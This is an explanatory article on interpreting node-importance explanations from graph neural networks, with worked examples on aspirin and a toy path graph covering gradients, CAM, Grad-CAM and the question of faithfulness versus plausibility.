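# Reading feature-importance explanations of graph neural networks: scattered highlights, noise and trust

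## Graphs, graph neural networks and importance scores

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects and the links between them. Molecules are a standard example, with atoms as the objects and bonds as the links. Suppose a GNN labels a molecule toxic and a chemist wants to know why. The chemist runs an explainer, a method that scores each atom by how much it mattered to the prediction, and marks the three atoms with the highest scores. No two of them share a bond. The chemist has to decide whether these atoms are evidence of how the network reached its prediction or just noise.

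The answer affects what the chemist does next. According to *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery* (2019), the prediction "toxic" alone gives a chemist nothing to act on, whereas seeing which part of the molecule is responsible immediately suggests ways to change it. But if the explanation highlights three meaningless atoms, a chemist who redesigns the compound around them wastes the effort.

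There is good reason to distrust an explanation that highlights scattered atoms, because chemists usually explain toxicity by functional groups, which are small clusters of bonded atoms such as the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens). Scattered atoms match no such group. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, object that two well-known explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, don't guarantee that the atoms they mark form one connected fragment. *Enhancing Model Learning and Interpretation Using Multiple Molecular Graph Representations* (2023) also notes that atom-level explanations are sometimes scattered, with inconsistent scores within a single substructure.

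But marks in separate places can also be correct. Wu and colleagues analyse a compound with three toxic groups (an aromatic nitro group, an aromatic amino group and a quinone), and its three most important atoms could easily be one from each. *SMILESGNN* (2026) presents GNNExplainer maps for the six molecules that its model most confidently labelled toxic. In two of them, the importance is diffuse but concentrates on amide linkers in the middle of the molecule and halogenated rings at the ends. Marking a single node can also be correct, as in the artificial "needle" data of *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), where one node determines the label.

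### The parts of a graph

Aspirin is small enough to work through by hand. Dietrich (2026), in *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us*, trains a toxicity GNN and gives it aspirin as a graph of 13 nodes and 13 edges. Nodes are the objects in a graph, and edges are the links between pairs of them. Here, each node is a non-hydrogen atom and each edge is a bond. Six carbons form a ring. One ring carbon carries a carboxyl group (a carbon and two oxygens), and the next carries a four-atom ester group ending in a methyl carbon.

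The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. The methyl carbon has degree 1 and the carboxyl carbon has degree 3. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. Dietrich uses 31 per atom, covering properties such as the element, the charge, the number of attached hydrogens and whether the atom is in a ring.

The adjacency matrix $A$ records which nodes are connected by an edge. For aspirin it is a table of 13 rows and 13 columns, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if atoms $i$ and $j$ share a bond and 0 otherwise, so each row sums to the degree of its atom. The atoms must be numbered to write the table, but the numbering is arbitrary. A prediction about a whole graph must therefore be the same for every numbering, as Bahi (2026) stresses in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*.

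The shortest-path distance between two nodes of a graph is the smallest number of edges on any route between them, and this is what distance on a graph means here. In aspirin, the methyl carbon is five edges from the carboxyl carbon, although the two side groups are attached to neighbouring ring carbons and a drawing may put them close together.

### Message passing

In each layer of a GNN, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought several existing chemical models under this one scheme, which goes by the name of message passing. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, had already introduced a particularly simple version, the graph convolution layer:

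$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node, which initially holds the node features. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with 1 added to each diagonal entry. These self-loops keep a node's own features in the mixture alongside those of its neighbours. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the node degrees, counting self-loops. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights learned in training, which all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer multiplies the normalised adjacency matrix with self-loops by the old features and then by the weights, and applies $\sigma$ to get the new features.

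The formula is easier to read for one node at a time. Node $i$ receives

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_j \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one. Take the carboxyl carbon of aspirin, for which $\tilde{d} = 4$. Its own features enter with coefficient $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.25$. The ring carbon next to it also has $\tilde{d} = 4$ and enters with 0.25. Each oxygen has only one bond, so $\tilde{d} = 2$ and the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$. All other atoms enter with zero. These coefficients depend only on the graph, and training changes nothing but $W$.

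The normalisation helps keep the numbers stable. Kipf and Welling note that in an earlier form of the layer, repeated multiplication could make the numbers explode or vanish as layers were stacked, so they added the self-loops before normalising. Dietrich uses a more elaborate layer that works on the same principle but computes a separate weight matrix for each bond from the bond's features, so that a double bond passes on a different message from a single bond.

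Each layer moves information across one edge, so after $L$ layers a node holds information from up to $L$ edges away. Dietrich's network has three layers, so the final numbers attached to aspirin's carboxyl carbon depend on nine of the 13 atoms, including the carboxyl carbon itself but not the methyl carbon.

To get a single prediction for the molecule, the network has to reduce 13 rows of numbers to one. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, call this step the readout, and a common choice is the plain average over the $n$ nodes:

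$$h_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(L)}$$

A small classifier then turns $h_G$ into a probability that the molecule is toxic.

This average matters for the three stray atoms because it doesn't depend on whether two atoms are neighbours. A network can therefore add up contributions from opposite ends of a molecule as easily as from one functional group. Message passing first blends information from each atom and its surroundings, so neighbours have some of it in common, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the atoms behind a prediction will be neighbours.

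### Predictions about graphs, nodes and links

Toxicity is a graph-level prediction because the whole graph gets one label. GNNs also make node-level predictions, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network, and link-level predictions, such as whether two people in a social network know each other. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation has to pick out something different for each type of prediction.

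For a graph-level prediction, an explanation usually has to pick out a subgraph that is enough to preserve the original prediction. The subgraph may lie anywhere in the graph, and several parts of the graph may contribute.

A node-level explanation has to show how much each surrounding node contributed to the prediction for one target node. Message passing limits how far away those contributing nodes can be. In a two-layer network on a citation graph, the features of a paper three citations away from the target have no influence on the prediction. Any two papers whose features did influence it are therefore at most four edges apart, though they need not be neighbours.

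An explanation of a predicted link has to identify the features or nearby nodes that made the link seem likely. Bahi describes a common way to score a possible link, which is to compare the final features of its two end nodes. This comparison depends on the neighbourhoods of both nodes. If the nodes are far apart in the existing graph, one should expect the explanation to be in two separate pieces.

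So scattered highlights are least surprising in link-level tasks and most constrained in node-level tasks. Classifying the toxic molecule is a graph-level task, where neither the task nor the readout determines how many separate pieces to expect.

### From scores to highlighted nodes

An explainer outputs an importance map, which gives each node (or each edge) a number for how much it mattered to one prediction. Llorente and colleagues add that importance in this sense is a property of the model. Another network trained for the same task may rely on other features, and its importance map should then differ.

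What "mattered" means also depends on the explainer. Wu and colleagues score a group of atoms by masking it and measuring how much the prediction changes. This method fails for the compound with three toxic groups. When any one of them is masked, the other two are still enough for a prediction of toxic, so the prediction barely changes and the masked group scores near zero (0.003 for the amino group). In two other compounds, the benzene ring that carried the toxic groups scored higher than the groups themselves, because only removing the ring left no toxic group behind. A group can therefore score low because other groups support the same prediction.

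To turn the map into a picture, someone must choose a threshold, or a number $k$ of top-scoring nodes to keep. The nodes kept are the highlighted nodes. Together with any edges between them, they form the explanation subgraph, which may be in several unconnected pieces. The threshold can greatly change which nodes are highlighted. Llorente and colleagues show the scores that two explainers gave to the same eight nodes around one target in Cora, a citation network. At a threshold of 0.5, the gradient-based explainer highlights four nodes and GNNExplainer three. At 0.36, the gradient-based explainer still highlights four, but GNNExplainer highlights seven. Whether a highlighted node has highlighted neighbours can therefore depend on the threshold.

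An isolated highlighted node is a highlighted node with no highlighted neighbour. Its degree in the full graph doesn't matter. If an explainer highlights aspirin's methyl carbon, one oxygen of the carboxyl group and a carbon on the far side of the ring, all three are isolated highlighted nodes, even though the ring carbon has two bonds. If it highlights the three atoms of the carboxyl group, none of them is isolated. An explanation can also be disconnected without containing any isolated highlighted nodes, for instance when it consists of two separate pairs of bonded atoms.

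Isolated nodes can easily arise by chance. There are 286 ways to choose three of aspirin's 13 non-hydrogen atoms, and in 160 of them no two chosen atoms share a bond. An explainer that marked three atoms at random would therefore produce isolated highlights like those in the chemist's picture more than half the time.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The chemist may be uneasy about the three stray atoms because highlighting them makes little chemical sense, or because the highlights don't accurately show how the network made its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the first concern plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and the second faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. That paper is about language models, but *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*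 (2022) uses the same definitions for GNNs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes the definition of faithfulness more precise by requiring an explanation to contain all the elements responsible for the prediction and no others.

A GNN can classify molecules accurately even when an explanation of its output looks implausible. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) labelled real molecules by rules they had invented, so they knew exactly which atoms ought to matter. One rule made a molecule positive if it contained a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. A GNN trained on these labels classified unseen molecules almost perfectly. But for one molecule, which the GNN scored 0.97, the explainer gave high importance to several ring atoms that the rule did not mention, which made the explanation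 implausible to a reader who knew the rule.

McCloskey and colleagues then changed those odd atoms and put one extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its score fell to 0.20. Because the edit changed more than one thing, it doesn't prove that every marked atom mattered. There is clearer evidence from a different rule, where the explainer had marked a single carbonyl carbon (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen) that was irrelevant to the rule. Changing that double bond to a single bond lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. The marks looked wrong because they reflected a coincidence in the training data that the network had learned.

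Without an edit of this kind, an odd-looking map is hard to interpret. Dietrich asks which atoms of aspirin the network relies on when it predicts damage to the membrane potential of mitochondria. The expected answer from pharmacology is the carboxyl group, which carries protons across the membrane. GNNExplainer gives the three carboxyl atoms only 0.646 times the average importance of the other atoms, and scores the ring higher. Dietrich concludes that the network has learned the wrong feature, probably because many of the active training compounds contain many rings. That may well be right, but the ratio compares the map with pharmacology, so it measures plausibility, and an unfaithful explainer could produce the same number. The network also gave aspirin a probability of only 0.069 on this test, so it's not obvious that the carboxyl group should have stood out.

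Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite failure, an explanation that looks right but isn't. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. So the chemist can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it highlights a familiar functional group or three scattered atoms.

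Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they measure proxies for it. The usual proxy for GNNs is fidelity, the change in the model's output when the highlighted parts are removed or when only they are kept. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts fidelity with plausibility, which it measures as agreement with a pattern that people expect an accurate model to have learned. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three such proxies can rank the same explanations differently.

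The chemist therefore scores the nodes, selects the ones to highlight, tests whether the selection differs from what noise would produce, checks that the network used those nodes, and then shows the result to the people who have to act on it.

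## Why highlighted regions are easier to read on images than on graphs

People who have seen an importance map have usually seen one on a photograph, as a heat map that puts the strongest colours on the most important pixels. If the colours cover a dog's head, the viewer can tell at once which part of the picture mattered, but the chemist with three separate highlighted atoms can't tell which part of the molecule did. Maps are harder to read on graphs even though several explainers for GNNs began as methods for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them. The photograph, the viewer and the way the explainer computes the map all help make an image heat map readable, and most of that help is missing on a graph.

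### What makes an image heat map readable

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so if a network relies on a dog's head, the pixels it relies on lie next to one another.

Similar neighbours also tend to get similar scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, work this out for a tiny CNN that applies one 3×3 filter to a grey image, then ReLU, and then adds up all the results. Suppose an explainer scores each pixel by the gradient, which is how fast the output $l$ changes as that pixel changes. Away from the border, the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ gets the score

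$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

where the $w_{km}$ are the nine filter weights, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. The score therefore depends only on a 3×3 pattern of ones and zeros around the pixel, which leaves at most $2^9 = 512$ possible scores. Across a uniform area such as a clear sky, the pattern is the same everywhere and so is the score. It changes where the image changes, so the map shows the outlines of objects. This happens even if the filter weights are random.

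A photograph also has a fixed layout. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* that an image can be seen as a lattice-shaped graph with pixel values as node features. This graph is unusually convenient because pixels that are neighbours in the data are also neighbours on the screen.

Then there is the viewer's own knowledge. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that people easily break an image down into meaningful regions. In one of their examples, a network correctly labels a photograph "train", and the heat map highlights the lines underneath the train. A viewer can guess that the network has learned to recognise trains by their rails. The map itself contains nothing but a score for each pixel. It is the viewer who recognises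 the rails, and who can then worry that the network would also see a train in other things that look like rails. (In another of their photographs, it apparently did.)

Finally, some popular explainers produce patches by construction. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the last convolutional layer of a CNN. This layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The importance map for class $c$ is a weighted sum of them:

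$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at one position of the grid, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that the final classifier gives to feature $k$ for class $c$. CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the image. For GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the grid is 7×7 and the input images are 224×224 pixels, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. One high value in the grid is enough to make a visible patch, and CAM cannot score a pixel separately from those around it.

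Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed Grad-CAM to extend the idea to other kinds of CNN, and it works in a similar way. Its map is a 14×14 grid for the networks they used. Before combining this map with a more detailed one, they enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells and gives the patches smooth edges.

Both teams also tested how well their maps located objects. They kept the pixels that scored above a set fraction of the maximum (20% for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM) and drew a box around the largest connected piece, so smaller stray marks elsewhere in the image didn't count.

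Zhou and colleagues think the coarse grid explains why the original GoogLeNet located objects less accurately than a modified version with a 14×14 grid (an error rate of 60.1% against 56.4%). Explainers that work directly on pixels show much finer detail, such as the stripes of a tiger cat. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that one such method gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph of both.

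### What a graph lacks

A graph has no built-in positions, so whoever draws it has to choose them. For example, suppose six nodes are joined in a chain and the two end nodes are highlighted. If the chain is drawn as a straight line, the highlights are as far apart as they can be. If it is drawn as a horseshoe, they are side by side, although still five edges apart. Both drawings are correct, but one appears to show scattered marks and the other a cluster. A drawing can also make neighbours look unrelated by placing them on opposite sides of the page.

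Whether a highlighted node is isolated depends only on the edges, not on how the graph is drawn. But the reader has to trace lines to find out, which becomes hard once hundreds of them cross. There is some evidence that people don't read network drawings this way. In a small study, *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024) found that participants mostly noticed clusters, highly connected nodes and thick links. Only one person pointed out a node that bridged two groups. After a longer look, participants also noticed recurring shapes, such as radial patterns, and wondered whether they meant anything. The study didn't involve GNN explanations, and coloured highlights would also attract attention, but it suggests that readers respond to the shapes on the page, some of which come from the layout.

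The number of neighbours also varies from node to node. The taxonomic survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan et al.) lists this among the main obstacles to reusing image methods, along with graphs not being grid-like and having no "locality information". Nodes do have neighbours, but their neighbourhoods have no standard size or shape. In an image, every pixel away from the border has eight neighbours if diagonals count, so a lone highlighted pixel is equally odd wherever it appears. On a graph, a lone highlight is much less surprising on an atom with one bond than on a node with 50 neighbours, any of which could have been highlighted too.

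Graphs also have no coarse grid to enlarge. Enlarging an image map works because new pixels can be added between any two positions, with values blended from those on either side, but a graph has no position halfway between two bonded atoms. Yuan and colleagues make a related point, that one can't resize graphs to give them all the same numbers of nodes and edges. When Pope and colleagues adapt CAM to graphs, they compute one score per node without enlarging the result. Message passing may make the scores of neighbouring nodes more alike, but no step spreads a single high score into a patch.

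Finally, readers recognise the content of images more easily than that of graphs. Yuan and colleagues call graphs "less intuitive than images and texts". They argue that anyone can understand a photograph, but understanding molecules, social networks and citation networks takes specialist knowledge, which even specialists still lack in parts of chemistry and biology. Some graphs have no node labels, and their class depends only on how the nodes are connected. A highlighted node in such a graph means nothing by itself, so the reader has to recognise the structure it belongs to.

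A second survey with the same title, the experimental *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, goes further and claims that highlighting, the usual way to explain image classifiers, is "not applicable" to graphs because they are inherently hard to visualise. That seems too strong, because scattered highlights are readable when the reader knows what each one is. Pope and colleagues highlighted scene graphs, which are easy to read. Each node is an object in a photograph, and each edge is a relationship between two objects. Their GNN classified the scenes as, for example, indoor or outdoor, and they showed the scores by drawing a coloured box around each object in the original photograph. If the boxes were around a bed and a lamp on opposite sides of a room, a reader would understand at once why the network chose "indoor", whether or not an edge joined the two.

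### Readers who cannot check the explanation

Pope and colleagues argue that explanations can help even more on graphs than on images, because non-experts "cannot intuitively determine the relevant context within a graph". Their example is finding the group of atoms that gives a molecule a particular property. A heat map adds little to a photograph labelled "dog", because the viewer can already see the dog. With a molecule labelled "toxic", the viewer may have no idea where to look, and three highlighted atoms would at least narrow the search.

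This is a good reason to want explanations of GNNs, but the readers who need them most are also the least able to notice when an explanation is wrong. Any viewer can see that either the network or the explainer has gone wrong when a heat map for "dog" covers the grass, but a non-chemist will see nothing strange in an importance map that highlights the wrong atoms. Such a reader can judge little more than whether the highlights form a neat group, and on many graphs even that depends on how the graph is drawn.

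Experts are better placed to judge an explanation, but only against what they already know. If the explanation is meant to discover which atoms matter, they may have nothing to compare it with. Pope and colleagues accept this limit in their own work and leave it to experiments to confirm that the groups of atoms they found are chemically meaningful.

### Readable image maps can still mislead

Real image heat maps are often unreliable, so it would be unfair to compare scattered highlights on graphs with an ideal one. Adebayo and colleagues tested the reliability of heat maps by comparing those of trained networks with those of networks that had learned nothing useful.

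One of their tests replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change drastically. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive values, gave almost the same map for a randomised network as for a trained one. Two other methods multiply the gradient by the input image, or do something close to it, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the ranking of the pixels by signed score had lost all relation to the original almost immediately.

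In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Several methods still produced maps in which a handwritten zero was easy to make out. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. They also found that some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that involves no trained network.

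*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Researchers still run the weight test on new image classifiers, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does, but a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

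One detail of the shuffled-label test seems to support the chemist's suspicion of scattered marks. Adebayo and colleagues report that the Grad-CAM maps became "more disconnected" when the network had learned from shuffled labels. They don't measure how disconnected the maps were, and the observation concerns images of digits. The fragments could be noise, or the explainer could have been working properly and accurately showing a network that had memorised its training images from scattered details.

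A heat map with a single connected bright region can also leave out part of the evidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sets of image patches that were enough for a CNN to classify an image confidently. It found about two such sets per image when they could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. The network often had more than one way to reach its answer, as with Wu and colleagues' compound with three toxic groups.

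If readable maps are also informative, people who see them should be better at predicting what the network will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 participants with technical backgrounds. Each participant predicted whether a CNN would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Each photograph came with 12 similar ones, labelled with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw importance maps for those 12. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network one layer at a time. The researchers chose this method partly because its maps follow the contours of objects, which most people in their pilot studies preferred.

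Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045). This is a small gain, and from a low base. The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who answered yes every time would have scored 71%. Participants did worst on the network's mistakes. Across both groups they correctly predicted 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%, probably for the participants with maps.)

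The maps did change what people paid attention to. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with maps named things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps. They mentioned background and colour less often, although a network may well use both. People could read the maps and took ideas from them, but this did little to help them predict the network's behaviour. The study covered only one network, one explainer and two kinds of animal, and a different combination might do better.

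How good a map looks also depends on its shape and how it is displayed. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in a photograph. People more readily accepted maps that spilled over the object's edges than maps that covered too little of it. They also preferred maps whose values were nearly all high or low, and their answers changed when the same scores appeared as a solid mask instead of a heat map or contour lines. If readers of graphs have similar preferences, they will prefer an explanation that marks a whole ring, which is contiguous and so easier to read, to one that marks only the two atoms that mattered, even when the second is more faithful.

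### Molecules as an intermediate case

Molecules have some of the advantages of photographs. Chemists draw them by shared conventions, with bonded atoms next to each other and bonds of roughly equal length, so a drawing of aspirin looks much the same in any textbook. Distance on the page is a fair guide to distance in the graph, though there are exceptions, such as aspirin's two side groups, which are drawn close together but connected only through the ring. Each atom's element is also known, and many functional groups have names.

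A chemist who can name the parts of a molecule can compare an explanation with established knowledge. *Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching* (2023) makes this comparison for MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. It generates small example graphs that represent what a GNN has learned about each class. Chemists associate nitro groups with mutagenic molecules, while carbon rings occur in both classes and so don't distinguish them. The generated graphs agreed with these rules, and nitro groups were much rarer in the graphs for the non-mutagenic class. A reader would have no such rules to consult for a network of unlabelled nodes with no standard drawing.

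Even in chemistry, the names for groups of atoms can be imprecise. Pope and colleagues note that "functional group" has no precise definition, and cite the remark that every medicinal chemist probably has a personal notion of what counts as one. Two chemists could look at the same highlighted atoms and disagree about whether they form a meaningful group.

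## Computing node scores with methods taken from image models

A chemist needs an explainer to score the atoms in a molecule, but two explainers can give different scores for the same prediction by the same network. One may highlight a single atom and the other a patch of five, even though both sets of scores are computed correctly. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

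### A network with one known signal

Take five nodes joined in a path and numbered 1 to 5. Each node has one feature, which is 1 at node 3 and 0 everywhere else. The network has two layers. In each layer, every node takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers, so the end nodes average two numbers and the others average three. There is no ReLU, and every learned weight equals 1. The readout is the average of the five final numbers:

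$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_i}\sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\,h_j^{(l)}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i^{(2)}$$

The first layer turns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0. The second layer turns that into 0.167, 0.222, 0.333, 0.222, 0.167, and the average of these is $y = 0.222$.

The whole output comes from node 3, since the output would be 0 if that node's feature were 0. A reader would therefore expect an explainer to highlight only node 3.

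### Gradients follow the shape of the graph

The simplest explainer taken from image models scores each node by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the node's features change. For node $n$ and class $c$, Pope and colleagues use

$$M_c(n) = \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_n}\right)\right\rVert$$

where $x_n$ is the node's list of features and $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before it becomes a probability. The gradient has one entry per feature. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and the double bars take the length of the resulting vector, which leaves one number per node. These scores refer to input nodes, before any message passing.

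There are other ways to combine a node's gradient entries into one score. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses the squared length and keeps the negative entries. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues, 2023) averages the absolute values, because the length gives a lot of weight to a few features with large gradients. The choice between length and average can reverse a ranking. If node A has gradients of 3 and 0 for its two features and node B has 2 and 2, A scores higher by length (3 against 2.83) but B scores higher by average (2 against 1.5).

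The path has only one feature per node, so this problem doesn't arise. We compute the gradient backwards from the output. Each of the five final numbers enters the readout with weight 0.2. The weight of a number in the middle layer is the sum of its contributions through each average it enters. Node 1's number enters its own average of two and node 2's average of three, so its weight is $0.2/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.167$. The five weights in the middle layer are 0.167, 0.233, 0.2, 0.233 and 0.167. Repeating the step gives an input gradient of 0.161, 0.228, 0.222, 0.228 and 0.161.

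This calculation doesn't use the feature values, so the map depends only on the shape of the graph and would be the same if the signal were at node 1. It also ranks nodes 2 and 4 above node 3, even though node 3 produced the whole output. Nodes 2 and 4 score higher because each end node has only one neighbour and gives it half the weight in its average. With Kipf and Welling's coefficients instead of plain averages, the gradient for nodes 1 to 5 is 0.179, 0.212, 0.210, 0.212, 0.179, so nodes 2 and 4 still rank slightly above node 3.

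These numbers are also the probabilities of where a random walk ends. The walk starts at a random node of the path and takes two steps, each time either staying put or moving to a neighbour, with every option equally likely. It ends at node 1 with probability 0.161, at node 2 with probability 0.228, and so on. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result for networks of averaging layers with ReLU. It uses gradients to measure how much each input node influences the final features of one chosen node. In expectation, this influence has the same distribution as the end point of a random walk that starts at the chosen node and takes one step per layer. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that every path through the network is equally likely to be active, but the influence maps of trained networks looked much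 like the random walks.

A long random walk of this kind spends more time at nodes with more neighbours. In deeper networks, plain gradients therefore tend to give higher scores to well-connected nodes, although the learned weights can counteract this.

The gradient is still correct, since raising node 2's feature by 0.1 would raise the output slightly more than raising node 3's by the same amount. The map misleads only readers who think it shows where the output came from. Baldassarre and Azizpour give an example in which a network predicts who will catch a disease from whom. A sick neighbour infects a healthy person, and the gradient assigns most of the importance to the healthy person, who would be even more infected at the end if they had been sicker at the start. This correctly describes the network's sensitivity, but few people would accept the healthy person's own initial state as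 the cause of the infection.

Several image explainers, such as guided backpropagation, modify the gradient to try to get a cleaner map. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. This would change nothing on the path, where the gradient is the same for every input. These methods give clearly different maps on images, but Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between them on GNNs. One possible reason is that guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and GNNs usually have few layers. Researchers still use the whole family. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), for example, includes five gradient-based explainers in its comparison.

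### CAM and Grad-CAM score nodes that have absorbed their neighbours

Class activation mapping (CAM) needs little change to work on a graph. In the version of Pope and colleagues, the score of node $n$ is

$$M_c(n) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k w_k^c\, h_{n,k}^{(L)}\right)$$

where $h_{n,k}^{(L)}$ is feature $k$ of node $n$ after the last layer and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The method works only if the network averages the last layer's features and passes them straight to the classifier.

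The path has one feature, with weight 1, so the CAM scores equal the final numbers: 0.167, 0.222, 0.333, 0.222, 0.167. Node 3 has the highest score, but the other four nodes also have positive scores even though they started at zero. This happens because CAM scores nodes at the last layer, where their values already include information from their neighbours. Node 1's score correctly measures what its final number adds to the readout, but that number came entirely from node 3.

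If a reader highlights the top three nodes, they get a connected group, nodes 2, 3 and 4, that looks like a region of evidence even though two of its nodes had no signal. If the signal at node 3 is replaced by a signal of 1 at each of nodes 2 and 4, the CAM scores become 0.417, 0.5, 0.444, 0.5, 0.417. The top three are again nodes 2, 3 and 4, but now node 3 has no signal. A connected region in a CAM map can therefore come from a signal at one node in the middle or at two nodes that aren't neighbors.

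How far a signal spreads depends on where in the graph it starts. Xu and colleagues show this on a social network with a densely connected core and sparse, tree-like outskirts. A random walk from the core can reach almost the whole network within a few steps, while one from the outskirts covers very little until it reaches the core. The last-layer features of different core nodes may therefore describe nearly the same large set of inputs, in which case a high CAM score for one of them is little evidence about that node itself.

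In one of the earliest uses of CAM on graphs, *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks*, Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2018) trained a GNN to predict sex from brain scans of 5,430 people. Each graph had 55 nodes, which stood for brain regions, and the GNN's predictions were correct about 88% of the time. Four regions were almost always among those with the highest CAM scores. All four belong to the default mode network, a set of areas that are far apart in the brain but active together during rest, so the scattered highlights made anatomical sense. A separate large study had also found a sex difference in the default mode network. But the GNN had five layers, each of which could draw on nodes up to nine edges away, so a last-layer node could have contained information from practically any region. Although the map is good evidence that the result is repeatable, it is therefore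 weaker evidence that the signal was in the measurements from those four regions.

Grad-CAM removes CAM's restriction on the architecture by computing the weights from gradients. For layer $l$, Pope and colleagues use

$$\alpha_k^{l,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{n,k}^{(l)}}, \qquad M_c^l(n) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{l,c}\, h_{n,k}^{(l)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. At the last layer of a network that CAM can handle, this gives the CAM map again, apart from a constant factor. On the path, the factor is 0.2.

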